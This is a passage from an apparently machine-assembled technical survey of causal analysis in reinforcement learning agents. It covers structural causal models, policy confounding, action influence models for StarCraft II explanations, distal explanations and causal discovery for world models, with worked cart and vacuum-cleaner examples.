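# Causal Analysis of Internal State Variables in Reinforcement Learning Agents

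## What an agent's state variables are and what causes what among them

Causal analysis of a reinforcement learning agent means trying to find out which of the variables the agent acts on cause changes in one another, in the agent's actions and in its reward. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and the next state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. Many agents are model-free, meaning they are neither given a model of how their environment changes nor explicitly trained to learn one.

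The standard formal model of the loop is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

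Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that reinforcement learning theory treats the state as a single symbol s, while a causal model needs a list of variables with a value for each. In practice, engineers usually have such a list (a location in a grid world is already a pair of coordinates). But someone has to choose the variables, and every causal claim about "the state" depends on that choice.

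### Three things that go by the name of state

The most obvious candidates for an agent's state variables are state features, the named and measurable parts of its surroundings, such as position, speed, humidity, or the number of workers in a strategy game. In a simulator, a researcher can read these features exactly and often overwrite them.

People also build summaries from the features, such as "close to the goal" or "stronger than the opponent". *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) illustrates these layers with a robot at a table that holds a red block and a blue block. One can derive each object's attributes, such as its position and velocity, from the robot's camera image, and then use those attributes to derive relations, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. "Leaning" may well be the right variable for explaining why a block fell, but it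 is not part of the robot's input. Setting it from outside is also ambiguous, because many arrangements of the blocks count as leaning and they can have different consequences.

An agent's state variables also include its hidden state, the activations inside its network, including any memory a recurrent network carries from step to step. Schulte and Poupart compare the hidden state to a belief state, a probability distribution over the parts of the environment that the agent cannot observe. Both condense a history of observations and actions into something the policy can use.

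A variable in an analyst's summary of an agent may not correspond to any activation in the agent's network. Suppose an agent must fetch a key before it opens a door. Whether it has the key is a fact about the environment, which an analyst may record as a yes-or-no variable. The agent can hold the key and open the door every time even if no activation in its network varies with possession of the key.

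### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of variables with one equation for each. Deng and colleagues use scurvy as their example. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy. In general form the equation for variable V_i is

V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of V_i, and U_i collects everything outside the model that also affects it, which analysts usually treat as random noise. This is a structural equation. It runs one way only: the right-hand side fixes the left, and nobody may rearrange it to conclude that curing scurvy puts fruit in the hold.

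The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The scurvy graph has an arrow from fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to scurvy, but none from fruit to scurvy, because fruit does not appear in scurvy's equation. Much of the graph's content is in its missing arrows, each of which is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Data alone often cannot establish such a claim.

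An intervention replaces one structural equation and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention do(X = x) sets X to x regardless of its causes, which amounts to deleting the arrows into X. Deng and colleagues call this a hard intervention; a soft one shifts the distribution of X but keeps some of its dependence on its causes. Setting X to a value differs from observing X at that value. In Schulte and Poupart's example, P(illness | visit) is high because illness is common among people who visit the doctor, but sending a person to the doctor does not make them ill.

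A confounder is a variable that affects two others and so makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a doctor who treats aggressively when she senses a severe underlying condition. Severe conditions end badly under any treatment, so the records can show aggressive treatment going with poor outcomes even where it helps. In symbols, with a hidden confounder u, state s, action a and reward R:

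E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

The two lines differ only in the last factor, which is the weight on each value of u. For the records, the weight is how common that value is among cases that received action a, and for the intervention, it is how common the value is among all cases in state s.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if one variable had been different. To calculate it with an SCM, the analyst works out the noise terms from what actually happened, makes the intervention, and then runs the equations forward with the same noise. Counterfactuals are harder to check than interventions because the case only happened once, so nobody can collect data on the result.

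Much of statistics and medicine uses another notation, potential outcomes. Each unit i has an outcome Y_i(1) under treatment and Y_i(0) without it, and the causal effect is the difference between them. Only one of these outcomes can be observed for any real unit. Averaging the difference over units that share the same other features gives the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Deng and colleagues call the two frameworks logically equivalent, while *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says more cautiously that the equivalence holds under some common assumptions. Potential outcomes are convenient for one treatment and one outcome. With ten state features that affect each other, plus an action and a reward, a graph is easier to follow, which probably explains why most work on agents uses SCMs.

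The phrase "structural equation model" has an older, looser use in the social sciences. There it typically means a set of linear equations that link unobserved traits, such as anxiety, to questionnaire answers, with coefficients chosen to make the model's covariances match those in the data. Many people who fit such models read the arrows causally, but a good match is evidence about covariances, and reversing an arrow can leave the match exactly as good. An SCM can use any functions, linear or not, and it also requires each equation to stay valid when someone sets the other variables from outside.

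### Where the arrows come from

An arrow in a causal graph of an agent can represent a dependence created by the environment's dynamics, by the policy, or by the computation inside the network. Published graphs often include more than one of these kinds of arrow.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that observes humidity, crop weight and solar radiation and chooses how much to irrigate a crop. Some arrows in its causal graph connect features within one day (humidity affects crop weight), and others connect one day to the next. Both kinds are part of the environment, while the arrows from the features to the irrigation decision are part of the policy. The action is a separate variable in this graph. Action influence models, an earlier design, put the action on the arrows instead, with a separate equation for each action.

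Environment arrows show what would happen to the crop if the air were drier and the watering stayed the same, and this would not change with a different agent. Policy arrows show what this agent would do if its readings were different. They can change with every round of training, but they would remain the same if the agent were moved to another field, even one where its behavior ruined the harvest.

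Neither kind describes how the network gets from readings to action. Wang and colleagues treat the irrigation policy as one function from all the features to the action, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out the network's internal computation. Two networks can produce the same action on every input, and so share every policy arrow, but compute that action differently. To find the arrows between activations, researchers have to change the hidden state itself and measure the effects.

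Arrows from different sources also combine into paths. Humidity affects irrigation directly, because the agent reads humidity, and indirectly, because humidity affects crop weight, which the agent also reads. The direct effect of a variable is the change in the outcome when that variable changes and the outcome's other causes are held fixed. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the other variables are free to respond.

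### A worked example

The difference can reverse the sign of an answer. Take a cart near the top of a smooth hill. Let p be its distance to the right of the summit, v its velocity and a the agent's push, and suppose that the velocity at the next step is

v' = v + 0.2p + 0.5a.

The slope speeds the cart away from the summit, hence +0.2p. The agent has learned to push back in proportion to the distance:

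a = -0.6p.

The direct effect of p on v' is +0.2. The path through the action contributes -0.6 × 0.5 = -0.3, so the total effect under this policy is 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1. A cart at rest one unit to the right of the summit would gain a velocity of 0.2 if nobody pushed it, but with the agent in control it ends the step with a velocity of -0.1, moving back toward the summit.

Both numbers are correct. The effect of the hill alone is +0.2, but explaining why the cart stays up also requires the total effect, -0.1. The total depends on both the hill and the policy. With a weaker policy, a = -0.2p, the total would be 0.2 - 0.1 = +0.1, and the cart would roll off.

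Suppose an analyst has only logs of the first policy and fits v' = v + βp + γa. In every row of the log a equals -0.6p, so the data determine only that β - 0.6γ = -0.1. Any pair of coefficients that satisfies this equation fits perfectly. The table gives four such pairs, with the velocity each one predicts for a cart at rest at p = 1.

| β (position) | γ (push) | v' under the policy | v' under do(a = 0) |
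|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.2 |
| -0.1 | 0 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | -0.1 | 0.5 |
| -0.4 | -0.5 | -0.1 | -0.4 |

In the second row's model, the agent's push has no effect and the hill is a valley. A million more log rows of the same behavior would not be evidence against this model, because all four models fit everything the agent has done so far. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent acted differently.

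Random variation in the action solves this. Let a = -0.6p + e, where e is a small random push independent of the cart's state. Suppose p = 1 and v = 0 at two moments, with e = 0.2 at one and e = -0.2 at the other. The total pushes are -0.4 and -0.8, and the resulting velocities are 0 and -0.2. Since the starting position and velocity were the same, the 0.4 difference in push caused the 0.2 difference in resulting velocity, so γ = 0.5 and therefore β = 0.2. Logs from two different deterministic policies would also work if the hill stayed the same, because the total effects of -0.1 and +0.1 under the two policies above give two equations that can be solved for β and γ.

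The amount of randomness needed depends on the noise in the environment. If each transition carries independent noise with standard deviation σ and the random push has standard deviation s, the standard error of the estimated γ after n steps is about σ/(s√n). With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 0.1 give a standard error of about 0.01. Pushes of size 0.001 give a standard error of about 1, twice the size of the coefficient. A nearly deterministic policy is therefore nearly as uninformative as a deterministic one, and training tends to make policies more deterministic.

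The same noise term also illustrates a counterfactual. Suppose the cart was at rest at p = 1, the agent pushed with a = -0.6, and the resulting velocity was -0.05 instead of -0.1. The noise on that occasion must have been +0.05. Had the agent not pushed, the velocity would have been 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 that do(a = 0) gives on average.

Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, which means estimating a system's equations while a controller is running it. According to *Identification of Disturbed Control Systems* (2019), its prominent feature is that fixing the feedback law removes any freedom to design the data. Most of the finite-sample results reviewed in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) rely on feeding the system white noise with no feedback. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*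 (2026) keeps the feedback on and splits the input into the controller's part and a known injected signal, much like the e above. The controller's part can depend on past disturbances, which would bias a plain regression. The injected signal is independent of those disturbances, so it can serve as an instrumental variable, one that changes the input and affects the outcome only through it.

### What an agent's own experience settles

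Agents that explore do inject randomness of this kind, and so one might think that they get causation for free. Schulte and Poupart argue for something close to that. A confounder of action and reward has to affect the action. When an agent learns online, from its own interaction with the environment, the only things that affect its actions are its observations (with the memory it builds from them) and its own dice. All the causes of the action are therefore available to the learner. If X includes every direct cause of the action A, then

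P(Y | X, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X, A = a),

and ordinary conditional probabilities are causal ones.

Their example is a hockey or football player who shoots exactly when he is healthy and close to the goal. He scores if he shoots while healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. The goalkeeper is unfit with probability 1/2. The player knows his own health, so for him the chance of scoring when he is healthy and close is 1/2, whether he chooses to shoot or someone makes him. A coach who learns from match records does not see the player's health. In the records, shots from close range score half the time. But if the coach orders a shot from close range, the player is healthy only half the time, and the chance falls to 1/4. If the coach saw the player close to goal and not shooting, he can infer an injury, so the chance that a shot would have gone in is 0.

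The argument is sound for the effect of actions on rewards and next states. It also holds for agents that learn from stored records of their own earlier play, and for any learner in a fully visible game such as Go. Schulte and Poupart exclude counterfactuals that take the actual outcome into account, such as "I missed; what if I had passed?" These need a causal model even in online learning.

Kori and Russo list positivity among the requirements for reading logged transitions causally, which means that each action must have some chance of occurring in each state. The cart's deterministic policy fails this requirement, and so does the player's. No record exists of the player holding back when he was healthy and close to goal, so we can't estimate from the records what would follow if he did. The equation above still holds as a statement about the model. A causal reading also depends on which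 variables the researcher logs. A researcher who logs an agent's state features but not its recurrent memory is in the same position as the coach, because the memory affects the actions and may carry information about the environment that the logged features lack.

A more important limitation for causal analysis of state variables is that the argument covers only the effects of actions, not the effects of features on one another. The agent randomises its actions, but not features such as humidity. In the irrigation case, cloud could raise humidity and cut radiation on the same day. Even after years of exploration, an agent with good estimates of what watering does could not tell from that correlation whether humidity affects radiation.

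The agent's own policy can create such correlations too. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the matching colour. It receives +1 at the right goal, -1 at the wrong one, and -0.1 per step. Once it has learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, its location reveals the signal, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Under this policy, arriving at the green goal always goes with +1. Under do(location = green goal), the reward is +1 or -1, depending on a signal the agent no longer remembers. Formally, a policy confounds a set of variables if the rewards or transitions they predict under that policy differ from those that follow when somebody sets the variables from outside.

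To test whether this happens, Suau and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds and evaluated them in altered versions that forced a detour, for example with a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. They used PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, and DQN, which learns from a buffer that also holds older experience. PPO's return in the altered versions rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN stayed optimal with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse with one of 10,000, where recent, nearly identical episodes displace the more varied older ones. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones stopped the decline in the maze with the signal, but not in a corridor where the agent must first collect a key. The paper leaves open how far the effect extends beyond these toy environments to realistic ones.

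In that corridor the agent cannot see the key once it has collected it. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) adds a variable to the agent's observation that shows whether it has the key, so nothing relevant is hidden and Schulte and Poupart's condition holds. Even without partial observation, a network can learn to ignore the key and rely on location, because on the usual route the agent always has the key by the time it nears the door. Suau finds that training on advantages (how much better an action is than the average in that state) counteracts the habit, whereas training on raw action values does not. This remedy is probably partial, since PPO normally uses advantages too and still failed in the earlier experiments. Suau also reports that batch size and the normalisation of advantages matter a good deal. As the policy becomes deterministic, the number of samples needed to undo a habit grows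 beyond what is feasible.

Setting the feature directly does break the correlation. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) starts a trained agent from states in which one feature is forced to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In the corridor, one line of simulator code can start the agent next to the door without the key. An agent that relies on location alone then walks straight to the door.

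## Structural equations fitted to a causal graph drawn by experts

The quickest way to get the arrows of a causal graph is to ask someone who knows the environment. In StarCraft II, a strategy game where players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponent's, any player can say without looking at data that barracks produce soldiers and that soldiers destroy buildings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) start from arrows of this kind and use the agent's experience only to fit the equations. They use the result, which they call an action influence model, to explain why a model-free agent took an action and why it did not take another.

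### One equation for each variable and action

An action influence model extends an SCM with the agent's set of actions, which must be finite. It has a separate equation, F_X.A, for each action A that influences a variable X, instead of one equation per variable.

A toy world from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) shows why someone might want different causal arrows for different actions. A robot vacuum cleaner stands on one of two squares, each clean or dirty, and can move left, move right or suck. Its position determines which square ends up clean when it sucks, but makes no difference to the dirt when it moves. A single graph that treats the action as another variable needs an arrow from position to cleanliness for every action, whereas an action influence model can include that arrow for sucking and omit it for moving. The paper describes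 an action influence model as a collection of SCMs, one per action, with |A| × |V| equations for |A| actions and |V| variables.

Madumal and colleagues use a simplified StarCraft II match with four actions and nine state variables. This allows up to 36 equations, but their graph has arrows for only five of them.

| Action | Variable the equation predicts | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| build supply depot | supply depots, S | workers, W |
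| build barracks | barracks, B | workers, W |
| train offensive unit | army size, A_n | S and B |
| attack | destroyed enemy units, D_u | army size, health and location; enemy location |
| attack | destroyed enemy buildings, D_b | the same four |

Supply depots raise the limit on army size, and barracks train the soldiers. The other four variables (workers, army health and the two locations) have no equation, so the model takes their values from the current state.

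The reward variables are the graph's end nodes, those with no outgoing arrow, which here are D_u and D_b. The expert's drawing determines which variables qualify, regardless of the reward function. Destroying enemy soldiers surely makes it easier to destroy the buildings they defend, but if an expert drew that arrow, from D_u to D_b, D_u would no longer count as a reward variable. An irrelevant variable would count as one if an expert included it and gave it no outgoing arrow.

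### Fitting the equations

The expert draws the graph before training starts; in the published experiments, the researchers did this themselves. While the agent learns, the program stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and updates the equations by regression on small random batches of stored transitions. Each transition updates only the equations tied to the action the agent took. For example, a step on which the agent built a supply depot updates the depot equation but not the other four.

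Any regression method can fit the equations. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Fitting the StarCraft II equations took 0.14 seconds with linear regression and 3.33 seconds with neural networks, and the networks predicted the agent's actions no better. The preprint of the same work, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), used only linear regression, on batches of 5,000 steps. The team wanted equations good enough to explain single decisions, which don't have to be as accurate as a model the agent could plan with.

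Exploration does not randomise state features, and splitting the data by action makes this limitation worse. The depot equation is fitted only to cases where the agent built a depot, so the action never varies. The regression can only capture how the number of depots correlates with the number of workers. Both numbers grow during a match, so elapsed time is a likely confounder, and the graph has no variable for it.

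### "Why not build barracks?"

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. In the example that Madumal and colleagues work through, the current state is

W = 12, S = 1, B = 2, A_n = 22, D_u = 10, D_b = 7.

The program first traces the action the agent took. The arrow labelled "build supply depot" ends at S, which makes S the head of the causal chain. From there a depth-first search follows the arrows until it reaches the end nodes:

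S → A_n → {D_u, D_b}.

A complete explanation lists every variable on this chain with its current value. Madumal (2020) warns in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that in a large graph this list could be long enough to overwhelm the user. The program therefore cuts the chain to a "minimally complete explanation", which keeps the head, the end nodes, and the variables with an arrow directly into an end node. A chain of seven variables, for example, would be cut to the first and the last two. The head gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last arrows represent its goal. The goal is included because psychologists have found that people rely heavily on goals when they explain actions. The depot chain is so short that the program cuts nothing from it.

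Next comes the action the agent rejected. Its chain is B → A_n → {D_u, D_b}. The program needs hypothetical values for this case, and the definition says how to get them: keep the current values of the variables upstream of the rejected action, then run the equations forward to fill in the variables downstream. For the example, Madumal and colleagues give

W = 12, S = 3, B = 2, A_n = 22, D_u = 10, D_b = 7.

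The program then compares the two sets of values and drops those that are equal. Only S differs, with an actual value of 1 and a hypothetical value of 3. A template turns this difference and the end nodes into a sentence for the user, which says that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The value S = 3 is surprising because S is neither upstream nor downstream of building barracks, so the definition gives no reason to change it. Running the barracks chain forward should change B, but B stays at 2. Only the depot equation in the graph returns a number of depots, so the 3 presumably comes from there, with W = 12 as the input. Madumal and colleagues call the value they need here the "optimal/maximum" one.

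But if one action builds one depot, the count should go from 1 to 2. The depot equation cannot add one to the current count, because that count is not among its inputs. A regression of depots on workers returns roughly the average number of depots the agent had after building one with this many workers. If the store held three such moments, after which the agent had 2, 3 and 4 depots, the equation could return 3. On this reading, the agent has fewer depots than it usually had at this stage of earlier matches, including the clumsy ones from early in training. This may be useful to know about the agent's habits, but nothing in the procedure makes 3 optimal.

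### The graph, the actions and the linear equations

Madumal and colleagues argue that the directions of the arrows are much easier to write down by hand than a full model of the environment, and that data can test them. The claim about ease is convincing for a game with nine variables, but the claim about testing is weaker because several graphs often fit the same logs equally well.

The StarCraft II graph also omits things that matter to the question in the example. Depots and barracks compete because both cost minerals, the game's currency, but the graph doesn't include minerals. It has no arrow from attacking to the size or health of the agent's own army, although armies lose soldiers when they fight. An agent might well hold back from an attack to spare its troops, but explanations generated from this graph could not include that reason.

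In its follow-up work on distal explanations, Madumal's group drew the causal graphs for all six environments by hand and acknowledged that this may become infeasible in larger domains. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) raises the same objection and adds that action influence models explain individual actions but do not find patterns across whole episodes.

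The model requires a finite set of actions, which rules out most robots. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot and one of the six test environments, takes four continuous motor commands at each step. Dividing each command into ten levels would give 10,000 combined actions, each with its own equations and a small share of the data. Madumal and colleagues say their model cannot handle this case accurately. Yu and colleagues object that splitting the data wastes samples even with a modest number of actions, because nothing the program learns about a variable under one action carries over to the others.

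In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to tying arrows to actions for a different reason. In a strategy game, each type of unit can do only a few things. Attacking units can only attack, so the arrow from them to the enemy base is present whenever they are destroying it, and a person watching the game can already see that. This objection seems right about the arrows but is less damaging to the equations, because it isn't obvious from watching how many buildings an army of 22 would destroy compared with an army of 10.

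As for linearity, Madumal and colleagues call it a strong assumption, one that they could get away with for a small number of state variables. The army equation shows where it could go wrong. In linear form it is

A_n = α + βS + γB,

which credits every extra depot with β more soldiers. In the game, a depot helps only when the army has reached its size limit, and without barracks it produces no soldiers at all. Decision trees and neural networks can represent such conditions. That they did not help much in the tests is only mild reassurance, because the tests scored predictions of the agent's next action and did not check the hypothetical values that go into the explanations.

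### Effects of the action and reasons of the agent

The most important assumption is that the agent acts to obtain the rewards shown in the graph. All five equations predict what happens in the game after an action, but none predicts which action the agent takes. In terms of the irrigation example, the model has environment arrows but no policy arrows.

If an agent picked among the four StarCraft II actions at random, one could still fit the same five equations to its stored transitions. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program would trace the chain from S to D_u and D_b and report that the goal was to destroy more units and buildings. It would give this goal for every action of every agent because the goal comes from the expert's graph, in which all four actions lead to the same two end nodes.

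A trained agent that wins matches presumably picks actions for effects somewhat like these. Explanations can mislead when an agent gets the right result in the wrong way, which is also when they would be most useful. For the agent that walks to the door out of habit and ignores whether it has the key, an expert's graph would still have an arrow from having the key to opening the door. The explanation would therefore mention the key, and on the usual route it would sound sensible.

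Madumal and colleagues need the same assumption to predict actions. Their program runs every equation on the current state, finds the one whose output differs most from the variable's actual value, and predicts the action attached to that equation. They reason that an agent trying to follow the optimal policy will correct the largest shortfall. With linear equations, the rule was right about 95% of the time for the StarCraft II agent and 57% for BipedalWalker. The published rule compares raw differences, so a shortfall of five soldiers outweighs a shortfall of two depots, whatever each is worth in the game. When a prediction fails, the equations may be wrong or the agent may not be correcting shortfalls, and the accuracy score doesn't show which.

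### Distal explanations

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal's group concedes that structural equations show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. The follow-up keeps the expert's graph but takes the reasons from a surrogate, a simpler decision tree trained on stored pairs of the agent's states and actions. To keep the tree readable, the team limits it to as many leaves as the agent has actions, which for StarCraft II means four leaves and three yes-or-no tests. Even at this size, the tree predicted the agents' actions better than the structural equations did in all six environments.

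To answer a "why" question, the program follows the tree from its root to the leaf for the chosen action and keeps only the features tested along that path that are also on the action's causal chain. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot when it has an army of 4 and one barracks, and the tree tests both features. Of the two, only army size is on the causal chain S → A_n → {D_u, D_b}, so the explanation includes the army of 4 and the goal of destroying units and buildings, but not the barracks.

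This step seems to remove a causally relevant variable, although the team regards it as a filter for irrelevant ones. If the tree is a faithful copy of the policy, the number of barracks helps determine whether the agent builds a depot, so it is a cause of the action. The program deletes it because it is not an effect of the action, but a user who asked why the agent acted would probably have wanted to know about it.

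For "why not" questions, the program looks for a small change of state that would have changed the tree's prediction. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot, and the path to the "build depot" leaf includes the test B > 2, where B is the number of barracks. Starting with the test nearest the leaf, the program moves the feature 0.01 past the boundary. This sets B to 1.99, and the tree now predicts "build barracks". Since barracks come in whole numbers, this means that with two or fewer, the agent would have built another. B is on the causal chain of the rejected action, so the program keeps it in the explanation, which contrasts the actual value of 3 with 1.99.

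The original model's explanation for the same question was a shortage of depots. The tree's explanation, that the agent already has enough barracks, is closer to what the user asked, and one can test it by setting B to 2 in the simulator and observing what the agent does. It could fail that test because the tree was trained on logs, where the number of barracks increases as the match goes on, so a split on B may stand in for some other feature that the network uses.

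A "distal" action is a later action that the current one makes possible. In the team's study, 30 people explained an agent's behavior in their own words and often mentioned what the agent would do next. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which lets ice form, and somebody slips on the ice. In StarCraft II, building barracks enables training soldiers, who can then attack.

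A model-free agent has no list of preconditions that would reveal such chains, so the team trains a small recurrent network, with a hidden layer of ten units, on sequences of states and actions from the store. The network learns to predict the next action on the causal chain and the expected total reward. The program adds the predicted action to the explanation only if it is on the current action's causal chain. In the original model, the explanation for training a soldier instead of building barracks is that more soldiers serve the goal of destroying units and buildings. The distal version adds that the army is below an optimal size of 18 and that training a soldier enables an attack.

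The recurrent network learns which actions tend to follow others, which is weaker than learning which actions enable others. The game's rules do require barracks before soldiers can be trained. But an agent that always attacked right after training a soldier, even though its army was already large enough, would produce the same sequences as one that needed the extra soldier first. The network would predict "attack" in both cases, the expert's graph would allow the prediction, and the user would read that the soldier had enabled the attack.

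## Causal graphs and world models learned from recorded play

Researchers can also look for the arrows in an agent's stored transitions, without asking an expert. Their basic tool is a test of conditional independence. Variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for someone who already knows Z, learning X does not change the probabilities of Y:

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z).

In the scurvy example, sailors who eat more fruit get less scurvy, so fruit and scurvy are dependent. But among sailors with the same vitamin C intake, those who eat more fruit get no less scurvy. An analyst who started with a line between every two of the three variables would therefore delete the line between fruit and scurvy. The lines that connect vitamin C to fruit and to scurvy stay, because both pairs remain dependent whatever the analyst holds fixed.

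The remaining lines have no direction yet. A chain from fruit through vitamin C to scurvy, the same chain reversed, and a fork with both arrows leaving vitamin C all imply the same single independence, so no independence test can tell them apart, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. A collider, where two arrows meet at one variable, can be distinguished from these. Suppose the football coach orders a shot from close range whatever the player's health. The player's health and the goalkeeper's fitness are independent, and both affect whether the shot goes in. But among the shots that missed, they are dependent: if the player was healthy, the goalkeeper must have been fit. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so the analyst can draw both arrows into the result of the shot.

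The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, automates this reasoning. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) divides it into three steps: delete the line between two variables if any test finds them independent, find the colliders, then direct as many of the other lines as possible. A modified version, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for any number of hidden variables, according to *Causal Structure Learning* (2017). FCI needs extra tests, and it puts a circle at any end of a line where the data don't determine whether there is an arrowhead.

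If some variables in recorded play describe the situation before a step and the rest describe it afterwards, every causal arrow between the two groups must point forward in time. The analyst only has to decide which of those arrows exist.

### What can go wrong with the tests

Time order does not reveal hidden common causes. If cloudy spells last for days and nobody records cloud cover, today's humidity will help predict tomorrow's radiation even if humidity has no effect on radiation. The tests will keep the line between the two, and time order will make it an arrow from humidity to radiation.

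The records must also contain enough variation. Under the cart's policy a = -0.6p, the position and the push determine each other, so neither varies when the other is held fixed. Testing either one this way therefore shows no dependence, and the analyst deletes both arrows into the next velocity, even though that velocity clearly depends on at least one of them.

Researchers usually assume faithfulness as well, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it and never because effects happen to cancel. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that the chance of such a coincidence is extremely low. That is reasonable for most natural systems, but a good controller cancels effects on purpose. Suppose the cart starts at rest and the agent pushes with a = -0.4p + e, where e is a small random push. Then

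v' = 0.2p + 0.5(-0.4p + e) = 0.5e.

The position affects the next velocity along two paths whose effects cancel exactly. The PC algorithm would find position and next velocity independent and delete the line between them. Because they become dependent once the push is known, it would then treat the push as a collider and draw an arrow from the next velocity back to the push. Time order rules out this backward arrow but does not restore the deleted line. Comparing steps with the same push restores it, because among those steps the next velocity rises by 0.2 for each unit of position.

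Even when all these assumptions hold, a test on a finite sample can be wrong. If it misses a real dependence, the graph loses a true arrow, and if it detects a dependence that doesn't exist, the graph keeps a spurious one. Averin and colleagues regard the assumption that the tests are correct as arguably the most fragile in practice.

### The causal world model

Yu and colleagues apply such tests to an agent's transitions and fit neural networks to the resulting graph. This produces a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups their work with two other projects that learn a sparse causal model instead of drawing one by hand.

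The inputs u are the state features and the action's components. The outputs v are the features at the next step, plus outcomes such as whether a spacecraft crashed. Arrows run only from inputs to outputs, and the program tests for each one separately. Input u_i is a parent of output v_j if the two are dependent given all the other inputs.

Holding all the other inputs fixed deals with two sources of false arrows. First, the policy makes actions depend on features, so a feature will correlate with anything the action affects. Second, even if the actions are random, features can correlate because they share a history. In StarCraft II, for example, many counts grow with elapsed time. Yu and colleagues include elapsed time among their inputs, unlike Madumal's group.

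The team proves that this rule finds the right parents under two assumptions: faithfulness, and independence of the outputs from one another given the inputs. Because of the second assumption, an effect within a single time step gets no arrow of its own. They also prove that the parents are the same for every policy that keeps the data faithful, as environment arrows should be. This excludes the cart's deterministic policy. For their lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft, the researchers added noise to a trained policy and recorded 150,000 steps.

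Statistical tests lose power as the number of variables held fixed grows, according to Averin and colleagues, and this rule always holds the maximum number fixed. The threshold for keeping an arrow is also a choice, and a higher threshold keeps more arrows. Yu and colleagues used 0.05 when they explained the lander's decisions and 0.4 when they trained an agent inside the model. They prove that extra arrows never make a well-trained model's predictions worse on average, so a graph that is easy to read may omit arrows that improve the predictions.

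### Attention networks as structural equations

Each output has its own network, which takes only that output's parents as inputs and returns a probability distribution. For a numeric output such as velocity, the network predicts a mean and a variance. Training raises the probability that the networks assign to the recorded transitions.

Inside the network, each parent feature contributes a vector, and so does the action. The network adds these vectors with weights that sum to 1 and decodes the total into the prediction. The weight of feature i is

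α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q)),

where the sum runs over the parent features, and the action gets the remaining weight. The vector k_i belongs to feature i and stays fixed after training. The vector q comes from a small recurrent network that reads only the action. The weights therefore depend on the action and not on the current values of the features.

This property lets the program recover an action influence model by treating a feature as a parent under a given action only if its weight exceeds a threshold. As a made-up example in the vacuum-cleaner world, suppose the output is whether the left square will be clean, and training has produced the scores k · q.

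| Action | Score of position | Score of current cleanliness | Weight of position | Weight of current cleanliness | Weight of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suck | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| move left | -3 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, position is a parent when the robot sucks but not when it moves. This result did not require splitting the data by action. Continuous actions work the same way, because the recurrent network accepts any numbers as input. The lander's action is a pair of throttle settings between -1 and 1, and each pair produces its own weights.

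However, a weight is a share of a sum, not the size of a causal effect. If the vector for position were the same at every position, moving the robot would not change the prediction, however large the weight. Yu and colleagues saw a related failure when they skipped the independence tests and gave the networks every input. In their StarCraft II task, game time then received a weight of about 0.78 in the equation for the number of supply depots. The agent always built more depots as the match went on, and the network had learned that correlation.

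### Following a chain from depots to marines

To explain an action, the program uses the recorded steps that follow it if they exist, and otherwise simulates the most likely future with the world model and the agent's policy. It copies the graph once for each step, keeping only the arrows whose weights pass the threshold under that step's action. For the action being explained, it also leaves out arrows into variables that the action does not affect. A search then marks every path that ends in a reward.

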